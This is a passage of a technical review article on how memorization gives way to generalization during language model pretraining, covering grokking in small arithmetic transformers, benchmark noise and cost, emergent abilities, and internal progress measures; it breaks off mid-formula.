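# Tracking the shift from memorization to generalization in language model pretraining through internal signals

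## Memorization, generalization and grokking in language model training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers build one mainly through pretraining, a long first stage in which the network is trained to predict the next piece of text over trillions of words. Early in that stage, a model does little more than reproduce the statistics of its training text. Later it can handle tasks that the text never contained, and developers would like to know when this change happens. Test scores are a poor guide to the timing, so several research groups have looked for signs of the change in the network's weights, activations and routing of computation. How well that works depends a good deal on the definitions of "memorization" and "generalization", and researchers have defined both in several ways.

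### Next-token pretraining

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights (its parameters, the numbers that define the network) so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of n tokens,

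loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

and the unit is the nat. A loss of zero would mean complete certainty about every token. A 160-million-parameter model that Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained on simple children's stories reached about 1.11 nats on stories outside its training set. That works out to a typical probability of one in three for the correct token.

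At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and an optimizer shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Research on what happens during pretraining relies heavily on the few developers who publish their checkpoints, and the Allen Institute for AI is the main one in this literature. It released a checkpoint for every 5,000 steps of its OLMoE run (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). It also released all the intermediate checkpoints of a newer family, Olmo 3, which it pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). For the 32-billion-parameter version, the first 5.5 trillion tokens took more than six weeks on up to 1,024 processors.

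The network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called the token's hidden state, from the hidden states in the layer below. The top-layer hidden state of the last token determines the probabilities for the next token, so many studies examine it first.

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer also contains a large set of small sub-networks, or experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

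output(x) = Σ (router probability of expert i) × (output of expert i for x), summed over the chosen experts only

OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and its router picks 8 for each token, so the model uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters at a time. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts from 64. The router's choices are discrete and easy to record, and they give a more convenient trace of how the model handled each input than anything available in a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

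### Three meanings of memorization

The most familiar meaning of memorization is verbatim recall. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the standard definition. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token prefix in the training data and the model, prompted with that prefix, produces the string by always choosing the most probable next token. In the paper's example, a model has memorized the training sentence "My phone number is 555-6789" in this sense if it completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789".

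Memorization can also mean low loss on a training sample, but a model can have low loss on a sentence without reproducing it. Suppose a training sentence that begins "My phone number is" has seven tokens, and a model gives probability 0.9 to each of the first six and 0.4 to the last, "6789", but 0.5 to "1234" in that last position. The average loss is (6 × 0.105 + 0.916) / 7, or about 0.22 nats, a fifth of the loss of Nguyen's model on ordinary stories. By most loss criteria the model has memorized the sentence, but when prompted with "My phone number is", it gives the wrong number because "1234" is more probable than "6789".

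The remaining meaning is agreement with the corpus's short-phrase statistics. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts by counting:

p(next token | previous n−1 tokens) = count(previous n−1 tokens, then this token) / count(previous n−1 tokens)

In a large corpus, thousands of different numbers follow the words "phone number is". A language model that assigns them probabilities in proportion to their counts matches the corpus's short-phrase statistics perfectly, but it cannot recall a particular sentence containing one of the numbers and has a high loss on the digits. Memorizing that sentence makes a model put nearly all its probability on one continuation, and so depart from the short-phrase statistics. Researchers can therefore correctly report opposite trends for the same model, depending on whether they measure agreement with these statistics, recall, or loss.

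In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) measured agreement with corpus counts as the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and those the counts imply, which they named distributional memorization. One version, the infinity-gram measure, counts the longest preceding phrase that occurs in the corpus. They defined distributional generalization as a low correlation. That definition is weak on its own, since a freshly initialized network that outputs noise would also score low, and it is informative only alongside a measure of whether the answers are right.

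Models pass through n-gram-like behaviour during training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of 1,418 model checkpoints with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5. The predictions correlated best with single-word frequencies early on, then with two-word statistics, then with longer phrases, and the correlation with shorter phrases fell at each step. The pattern held for three architectures and for sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It is less clear how n-gram-like a model remains at the end of training. Nguyen found a counting rule that matched the model's top prediction in 79% of cases on the children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. But he selected the best-fitting rule for each context after seeing the prediction, so these figures describe the outputs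 and do not show that the network computes them by counting. A good model should also agree with n-gram statistics some of the time, since a plain 5-gram model in Liu, Min and colleagues' *Infini-gram* (2024) gave the right next token in human-written text 29% of the time.

### When a correct output is not a memory

Even verbatim recall, apparently the safest of the three measures, is an imperfect sign of memorization, because a model can easily produce some text it has never seen. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a string that counts upward, "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model that has learned the pattern will continue it perfectly whether or not the string was in the training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a question about 2 to the power of 100,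 whose answer a model might have stored or worked out.

How much apparent recall is just ordinary predictability depends on the length of the text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with the openings of Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some not. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced the passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as those from within it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall was predictability. They also reran a published method that searches for a short prompt that elicits a target sentence. It worked equally well on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

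A cleaner definition of memorization is the difference that seeing a text in training makes to a model's accuracy on it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this as counterfactual memorization, which is measured by training many models on random subsets of the data. The score for a text is the average accuracy on it among models that saw it minus the average among models that did not. This is probably what most people mean by memorization, but measuring it requires hundreds or thousands of training runs, so nobody applies it to a large model.

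Morris and colleagues use an approximation that is easier to compute: how many fewer bits it takes to encode a text with the model than with a good general model of the language. By training small models on random strings, which contain nothing to generalize, they estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, OLMoE's 6.9 billion parameters would hold about 25 billion bits, or about 0.006 bits for each of the roughly 4 trillion tokens in its corpus. This estimate extrapolates from far smaller models without experts, but no plausible correction would let OLMoE store its corpus. Its low loss on an average passage must therefore come mostly from regularities that the passage shares with other text.

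In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) make the most direct attempt to find a delayed transition in pretraining. They count a training sample as memorized once its loss has settled at a low value for the rest of the run. They acknowledge that a sample's loss can settle before the model has trained on that sample, and that earlier work might have called this generalization.

### Two meanings of generalization

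In machine learning, generalization usually means low loss on unseen text. Developers hold some documents out of training and check whether the loss on them falls along with the training loss. If training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the model is overfitting.

Users of a language model care more about success on a new task, such as solving a mathematics problem, writing a function that passes its tests, or answering a question about a legal document. Developers measure this with benchmarks, often after training the model further to follow instructions. Low loss and task success don't always go together, because loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the exact tokens in the reference text, whereas any correct answer usually counts as success on a task. A program whose variable names differ from the reference can pass every test and still have a high loss.

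How much a model relies on its training text also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues found that larger models did better on trivia questions, translation and grade-school mathematics. Larger models also agreed more with corpus statistics on trivia, but less on the other two tasks. There may therefore be no single point in training when a model generalizes, and any claim about when it did so needs to specify the task.

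### The original grokking result

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea that generalization might arrive late and suddenly. They trained a two-layer transformer (the standard architecture of language models) with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic. In the best-known run the operation was division modulo 97, in which results wrap around so that every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 lies between 4 and 6. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the other half.

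The network answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the test equations stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and became near-perfect only close to step 1,000,000. With 4,656 training equations and the paper's usual batch size of 512, one pass over the data takes about nine steps, so the network fitted its training set after roughly 100 passes but needed about 110,000 to generalize. Its loss on the test equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, and by ordinary standards that rise would have been a good reason to stop training. Power and colleagues called the late jump in test accuracy grokking.

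They acknowledge that the conditions were special. For this run they left out weight decay, which pushes weights to be small and speeds up generalization, to show how late the jump can come. The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. In a table of permutations, with 25 to 30% of the entries available for training, removing one percentage point of the entries lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves were much closer together. On one operation, the network never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

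Later experiments confirm that the delay is adjustable. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many widths on modular division. They measured the delay as the number of passes through the training data between 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy. Small models that could learn the task generalized with no delay, even when they could have memorized the whole training set. The delay became consistent only around the size at which a model could fit an equal amount of random data about as fast as it could learn the arithmetic. For the largest moduli they tested, 197 and 199, no model size showed a delay in every one of its ten runs.

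Morris and colleagues have since used "grokking" for the point at which a dataset exceeds a model's capacity and memorization of individual samples starts to fall. This shift need not involve any delay during training. Below, the word has Power and colleagues' original meaning of generalization that appears long after the model has fitted its training data.

### One pass over mixed data

Large-scale pretraining differs from this set-up in almost every respect. It makes far fewer passes over its data, a dozen or fewer in the examples below compared with 110,000 here. OLMoE made 1.3 passes over its corpus. A single pass was the norm in the early 2020s, but repetition has become more common as fresh text runs short. The Loopie models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) were trained for four passes over about 570 billion tokens, and *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites gains from up to 12 passes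 over synthetic data in Microsoft's Phi-4. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a token seen for the second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. By four to ten passes, depending on how much training each parameter received, the average repeated token was worth half as much as a fresh one. Popular passages such as software licences also recur within a corpus, so a model can see them more than once in a single pass.

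Language model pretraining repeats almost no data. On a first pass, every batch is new, so the loss on that batch before the weights change is loss on unseen text, apart from duplicates. The gap that Power and colleagues saw, with perfect training accuracy and test accuracy near chance, therefore cannot appear. Success on tasks can still arrive late, and grokking in pretraining has to mean this delay. Li, Fan and Zhou use the term this way, looking for benchmark scores that jump well after the loss on related training samples has levelled off.

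The data are also mixed. Web pages make up 95% of OLMoE's corpus, and its two dedicated mathematics sources about 0.6%. If the loss on those two sources fell by half a nat, the overall loss would fall by about 0.003 nats, so a real change in one ability can easily be hidden in the average. Power and colleagues also used the same kind of equation for training and testing, whereas a language model is trained to predict web text and then tested on subjects such as law or programming.

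So the loss is a poor guide to when a model gains the abilities that developers care about. There is some reason to think that the inside of the network might be a better one. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle that could be traced by repeatedly adding 8, a structure that nobody had supplied. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that in large models the number of dimensions the hidden states occupy falls, rises and falls again while the loss declines almost steadily. It is an open question whether any such internal change can show when generalization, meaning success on new tasks, emerges. Nearly everything in a network changes during training, so a useful signal would have to change when the task scores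 change and provide information that the step count does not.

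## The cost and the limits of benchmarking every checkpoint

The most direct way to learn when a model begins to generalize is to test every saved checkpoint on tasks that were not in its training data. However, each test takes time, and even scores for every checkpoint can give a poor estimate of when the change happened.

### What one evaluation involves

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text and often ignores instructions. *No Second Run* (2026) describes 801, a 30-billion-parameter MoE model. When its developers asked a pilot version for a dinner recommendation, it switched to a multiple-choice quiz about whether a sentence makes sense. They traced this habit to poorly filtered questions in the training data. Such a model can fail a test even if it has learned what the test is meant to measure.

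Evaluators deal with this either in the prompt or by further training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) put eight solved examples before each question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In their study of OLMoE, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each checkpoint before testing it. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and made three passes over a set of example instructions and answers. They kept the tuning light so that the scores would still reflect pretraining. But for the mathematics test, the tuning data were also mathematics problems, so some of the score may come from the tuning.

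Fine-tuning every checkpoint takes a lot of compute in total. The 801 developers tuned 23 checkpoints on 6.33 billion tokens each, making two passes for 13 of them and one for the rest. Together, these runs processed about 228 billion tokens, or 2% of the 11.8 trillion in the pretraining run.

The model then has to answer the questions, and on many tests it writes out its reasoning one token at a time. The result can differ between attempts, so Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per question to estimate how often a base model succeeds. Evaluating one checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on six benchmarks took 0.78 hours, compared with 0.05 hours for a probe that predicts the results from hidden states. At 0.78 hours per checkpoint, a run with 154 checkpoints would take five days to test.

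Models that reason at length take much longer to benchmark. Liu and colleagues spent 5.9 hours collecting the base model's answers to train their probe, and 112 hours doing the same for Olmo 3 Think, a version trained to reason before answering. Judging by the sizes of their question sets, they collected about 236,000 and 136,000 answers respectively, so each answer from the reasoning model took about 33 times as long. Part of the difference comes from two harder benchmarks that they gave only to the later versions. Tasks in which a model acts over many steps are even more expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a price of more than $2,200 to run a software-engineering benchmark once with the most expensive of three frontier models.

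Running ordinary benchmarks on every checkpoint of a base model costs little compared with pretraining, so cost alone is a weak reason to replace them. It is a better reason for tests of long reasoning or agent tasks, which base checkpoints can rarely attempt without further training.

### What the score depends on

Tuning checkpoints before benchmarking them can change when an improvement appears. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the average score of the untuned 801 model stayed near 61, which looks like a plateau, but the average for tuned versions of the same checkpoints rose from 65.3 to 66.8. In a later stretch, untuned scores stayed around 65 while tuned scores rose from 70.5 to 72.9. The rank correlation between tuned and untuned scores was 0.80 among the earlier checkpoints and only 0.44 among the later ones. However, the developers tuned each checkpoint only once. They also used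 different benchmarks for the two averages, so some of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests.

A checkpoint's scores can also understate what the model has learned. Developers usually reduce the optimizer's step size towards the end of a run, which improves performance, but intermediate checkpoints are saved before this happens. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models that had complete runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints did worse on both general tasks and mathematics.

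### Noise

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and its score has a sampling error. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, has 164 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score is √(0.25/164), or 3.9 percentage points, compared with 5 points on a 100-question test. If the errors of two checkpoints were independent, the difference between their HumanEval scores would have a standard error of 5.5 points, and a gain would need to reach about 11 points to stand out clearly. Both checkpoints answer the same questions, though, which cancels some of the error because a hard question tends to be hard for both. Even so, a gain of two or three points between neighbouring checkpoints on a test of this size is very weak evidence of when the model improved.

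Adding questions does not remove all of the noise, because the model itself fluctuates as training continues. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points, at a stage when one would expect little real change. They rate a benchmark by comparing this fluctuation with the differences it finds between models:

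signal = (largest difference between any two models' scores) / (mean score)

noise = (standard deviation over the last checkpoints of one run) / (mean score)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second. It is useful for choosing training data. Developers often train small models on several candidate corpora and assume that the best small model indicates the best corpus for a large one. Across benchmarks, the ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models ranked pairs of corpora in the same order as larger models did.

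Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) does this for BLiMP, a test of grammar, because scores varied within a run by more than the few-point differences of interest. Averaging also makes a change harder to date, because it turns a jump between two checkpoints into a gradual rise as long as the averaging window.

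### Scoring rules, chance and leaked questions

Even a noise-free score can move very differently from the underlying skill. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If one mistake spoils the answer,

probability of solving the problem = p¹⁰

As p, the probability of getting each step right, rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score on a ten-step problem goes from 0.1% to 2.8%, a change few benchmarks could detect. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 11% to 60%. Steady progress on the individual steps therefore looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough. When the breakthrough appears also depends on the length of the problem. A ten-step score passes 50% when p reaches about 0.93 and a five-step score when p reaches about 0.87, so the same skill would seem to arrive at different times on the two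 tests. Real steps are not independent, so the exact figures will differ, but any score that requires a fully correct answer has some of this effect.

Guessing on multiple-choice tests also hides early progress. With four options, random guessing gives a score of about 25%. A model that can answer 5% of the questions and guesses the rest averages about 29%, which on a 100-question test is less than one standard error above chance.

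A model can also score below chance if it does not produce a valid option. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further from 80 different random seeds. The training data were news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 models split into one group with scores near 0% and another with scores of 25% or above. The models near zero had failed to learn the answer format. A jump from 0 to 25% on MMLU is therefore evidence that a model has learned to choose an option, not that it knows any law or chemistry.

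Leaked questions can also raise benchmark scores. If a question appears in the pretraining corpus, the model may begin to answer it correctly shortly after training on that document, and the higher score would then reflect recall. Li and colleagues used a detector that estimates how likely a text is to have been in the training data, and dropped the 10% of test questions that scored highest. They chose 10% as a precaution because they had no reliable threshold, so it is not an estimate of how many questions had leaked. Such detectors rely on the probability the model assigns to a text, and the experiments on verbatim recall showed that a text can be probable without having been in the corpus. The filter may have removed some questions that were only predictable and missed others that had leaked.

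### The dispute over emergent abilities

A well-known dispute about model size concerned whether sudden improvements are real. By 2022, researchers had reported many "emergent" abilities, which larger models had and small ones seemed to lack entirely. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring, which is essentially the argument made above about ten-step problems. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. They accepted that some discontinuities might be genuine.

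Critics said that the choice of metric explains fewer cases of emergence than the earlier work had claimed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, on which changing the metric did not make performance predictable. It also objects to the earlier work's numerical test for emergence, which would not count scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% from four successively larger models as a jump.

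Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, studied how benchmark scores change during training rather than only with model size. They pretrained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the scores against the pretraining loss. The three models fell on nearly the same curve for each task. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. This turning point remained when the researchers replaced MMLU accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option.

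This is good evidence that discontinuous scoring does not explain every late improvement, but weaker evidence of a sudden gain in knowledge, since learning the multiple-choice format would also raise the probability of the correct option. The value of 2.2 is specific to the text and tokens in the experiment, so other developers cannot use it as a general threshold.

More recent work suggests that both sides were partly right. Zhao and colleagues found that their 80 models still formed two groups when compared by MMLU loss instead of accuracy. They also trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher with one run at each size could easily see a jump. So an average over many runs can be smooth even though each run either acquires the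 ability or fails to.

The same is true of timing within a run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from Pythia, a public suite with 154 checkpoints per run, could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. It covered ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size learned the task at very different steps, and some of the smallest models never learned it. The probability of the correct number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Because this measure is continuous, a scoring threshold cannot have created the jump.

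The models were small, the tasks were simple, and each task was tested with a single prompt. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks instantaneous may have taken several hundred steps. Still, if a narrow ability arrives at a different step in otherwise similar runs, the step count cannot show when a given run acquired it, but a signal from inside the network conceivably could. A broad benchmark combines many such abilities, so its score may rise smoothly even if each ability arrives abruptly.

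### Cheaper forms of benchmarking

Comparing an internal signal only with full evaluation of every checkpoint overstates the signal's advantage, because several other ways of benchmarking use less compute.

One way to save compute is to test fewer checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues first tested the final checkpoint, then used binary search to look for the step at which the model learned the task. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method assumes that a model keeps the ability once it has learned the task, which they checked for their tasks. On a noisy benchmark, where a score can cross a threshold several times, the search could easily find the wrong crossing.

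Another option is to test each checkpoint on fewer questions. Liu and colleagues tried a random 2% of each benchmark, which they calculated would take as much computation as their probe over 50 evaluations. On MMLU, the subset's score differed from the full score by 3.2 points, about what sampling error would predict for roughly 280 questions. The probe's error was half as large. The comparison puts subsets of small benchmarks at a disadvantage, since 2% of the 64 HumanEval problems they reserved for testing is a single problem.

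A carefully chosen subset of a benchmark can work better than the whole. Heineman and colleagues selected 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects for their high signal-to-noise ratios. Together, these subjects had a higher ratio than the full exam and predicted the ranking of training corpora more accurately, by 2.6 percentage points. Half of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so some of the gain probably comes from leaving out bad questions.

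Adaptive testing selects different questions for each checkpoint, as some school examinations do for each pupil. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, first used the results of 102 existing models to estimate the properties of every question, with the formula

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The test begins with one question, estimates θ from the answer, and then repeatedly chooses the remaining question that would give the most information about a model of that ability. The information in a question is a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer, so it is greatest when the difficulty equals the ability. For a question with a = 2, the information is 93% below this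 maximum if the difficulty is two units above the ability. The test therefore gives early checkpoints easy questions and later ones hard questions.

Hofmann and colleagues tested adaptive question selection on six pretraining runs, with 61 to 94 checkpoints from each. They measured noise by adding up the sizes of the score changes between neighbouring checkpoints and dividing by the net change over the run. With 50 questions per benchmark, noise was 19.1 for random questions and 6.5 for adaptive ones. On MMLU, adaptive selection beat random selection with a fiftieth as many questions. An earlier method, tinyBenchmarks, which uses 100 fixed questions, ranked models better than random selection but produced noisier score curves over training (30.5 against 19.8).

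Adaptive testing also showed progress that accuracy did not. During the last 30% of one OLMo 2 run, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, did not rise consistently, but the estimated ability kept increasing. Hofmann and colleagues treat a steady rise as a sign of a good measure and quantify it by the rank correlation between scores and checkpoint order. That is reasonable for a test of ability, but a count of training steps would score perfectly, so this criterion cannot show that a measure dates a transition correctly. The method also needs results from many earlier models, and it cannot distinguish between questions that all of those models failed.

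Perhaps the strongest rival to an internal signal is the log-probability of the correct answer. The evaluator gives the model the question and the reference answer together and calculates

bits per byte = −log₂ p(correct answer | question) / (length of the answer in bytes)

Lower bits per byte is better. Measuring it doesn't require the model to generate text, and it can show progress long before the first fully correct answer. For one-billion-parameter models, Heineman and colleagues found that using bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. On a set of harder mathematics problems, comparing small models by bits per byte identified the better of two training corpora 90% of the time, up from 51%, about chance, when the models were scored by exact answers.

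Like any loss, bits per byte can penalize a model whose correct answers differ from the reference. It also made some forecasts worse. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's result on SQuAD, a reading test, the error grew from 7.6% with the usual score to 27.8% with bits per byte. Even with a smooth curve, someone has to decide what level counts as generalization before dating the shift. But the calculation takes only one pass through the network for each question and answer. Signals based on hidden states or expert routing need a similar pass over some text, so they save little computation compared with this form of benchmarking.

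## Progress measures in small models trained on arithmetic

The best evidence that a network's internals can show a change before its answers do comes from models trained on arithmetic. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) worked out how a small transformer had learned to add, then checked how much of that method was present earlier in training. It called these measurements progress measures, a term that *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces to work on another toy problem. A progress measure improves smoothly, moves before the sudden jump in performance, and is causally linked to that jump.

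### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. Each training step was an epoch, or one full pass over the training pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

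The trained network represents each number as an angle. For a chosen whole number k, called the frequency, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network computes the cosine and sine of that angle. It adds two numbers by combining these values:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c:

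score(c) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A smaller example is 5 + 4 modulo 7, which equals 2. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. Using unrounded values, the first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 for the cosine of the sum, and the second gives 0.975 for its sine. These match the cosine and sine for 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the other four answers score below zero.

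A single frequency separates the 113 possible answers poorly. At k = 14, an answer wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network in the main experiment added up the scores at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more runs from different random starting weights produced the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between runs.

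Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. This is better evidence than the wave patterns they saw in the weights, because it shows that the network's answers depend on those five frequencies.

### Restricted and excluded loss

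The same deletions can be made in a half-trained network, and the two main progress measures are based on them. At each point in training, Nanda and colleagues recorded the network's raw scores for every possible answer to each of the 12,769 pairs. They then used a Fourier transform to express those scores as a sum of waves in a and b.

Restricted loss is the loss measured after deleting everything except the constant term and the waves that represent a + b at the five key frequencies. A low restricted loss means the addition circuit already works by itself, even if memorized answers still interfere with it.

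Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorized answers are spread over many frequencies, so this deletion should affect them little. A rising excluded loss therefore means the network is relying more on the addition circuit, even for pairs it had memorized.

The measures divided the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
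|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The training and test losses barely changed for about 8,000 epochs while the circuit was forming. Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, when the network lost the memorized component that had been interfering with its answers to new pairs.

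All five runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each, so the epoch count alone could not have predicted the jump to generalization. Restricted loss began to fall before the jump in every run. A useful signal for pretraining would also have to change before the model generalizes.

However, Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the final mechanism and apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also tried computing excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and taking the largest value, with broadly similar results. That version doesn't require the final frequencies, but it still requires knowing that the network will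 use waves to add. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no threshold for predicting when the jump would come.

### Weight decay and the length of the delay

It may seem odd that a network would replace answers that are already correct. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each step:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight + the update that reduces the loss

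Here η is the learning rate, set to 0.001, and λ is the strength of the decay, set to 1. At these values, a weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would halve in about 690 steps. Once the training loss is near zero, the loss has little effect on the weights, and decay favours whichever solution gives the same answers with smaller weights. The addition circuit needs smaller weights than memorizing thousands of answers does. The sum of squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, as this explanation predicts.

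*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proved a general version of the two-stage process for very small weight decay λ. The weights first follow the path they would take without decay, until the loss stops falling. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift towards solutions with smaller weights and the same training loss. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) reached a similar result for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not imply better test performance, since small weights often go with generalization but do not guarantee it.

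The theory also gives the approximate length of the delay. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) for linear models and found the same scaling in modular addition. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of several values of λ on addition modulo 97. No run generalized at λ = 0.01 or below. All ten generalized at 0.1, after about 12,700 steps on average, and at 1.0, after about 2,100. Only three generalized at 2.0, and none did at 5.0. The paper's formula, which also allows for how far the weights have to shrink, accounts for most of the change in the delay between 0.1 and 1.0, but the remaining factor, which should have been constant, fell by about 30%.

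It is less clear whether weight decay is necessary. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, although randomly switching off neurons during training could replace weight decay. Power and colleagues' best-known run had no weight decay at all. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. Without weight decay, generalization sometimes begins and then stops because rounding errors reduce the gradients from many training examples to zero. Some of the apparent need for weight decay may therefore come from the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

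Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, constructed a model simple enough to solve, in which the delay appears without weight decay. Each example has one faint feature that always gives away the right label and many noise features that carry no information. Some noise features match the training labels by chance, so the model quickly uses them to fit the data, while its weight on the real feature grows slowly. Its accuracy on new examples is

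test accuracy = Φ(θ / ‖w‖)

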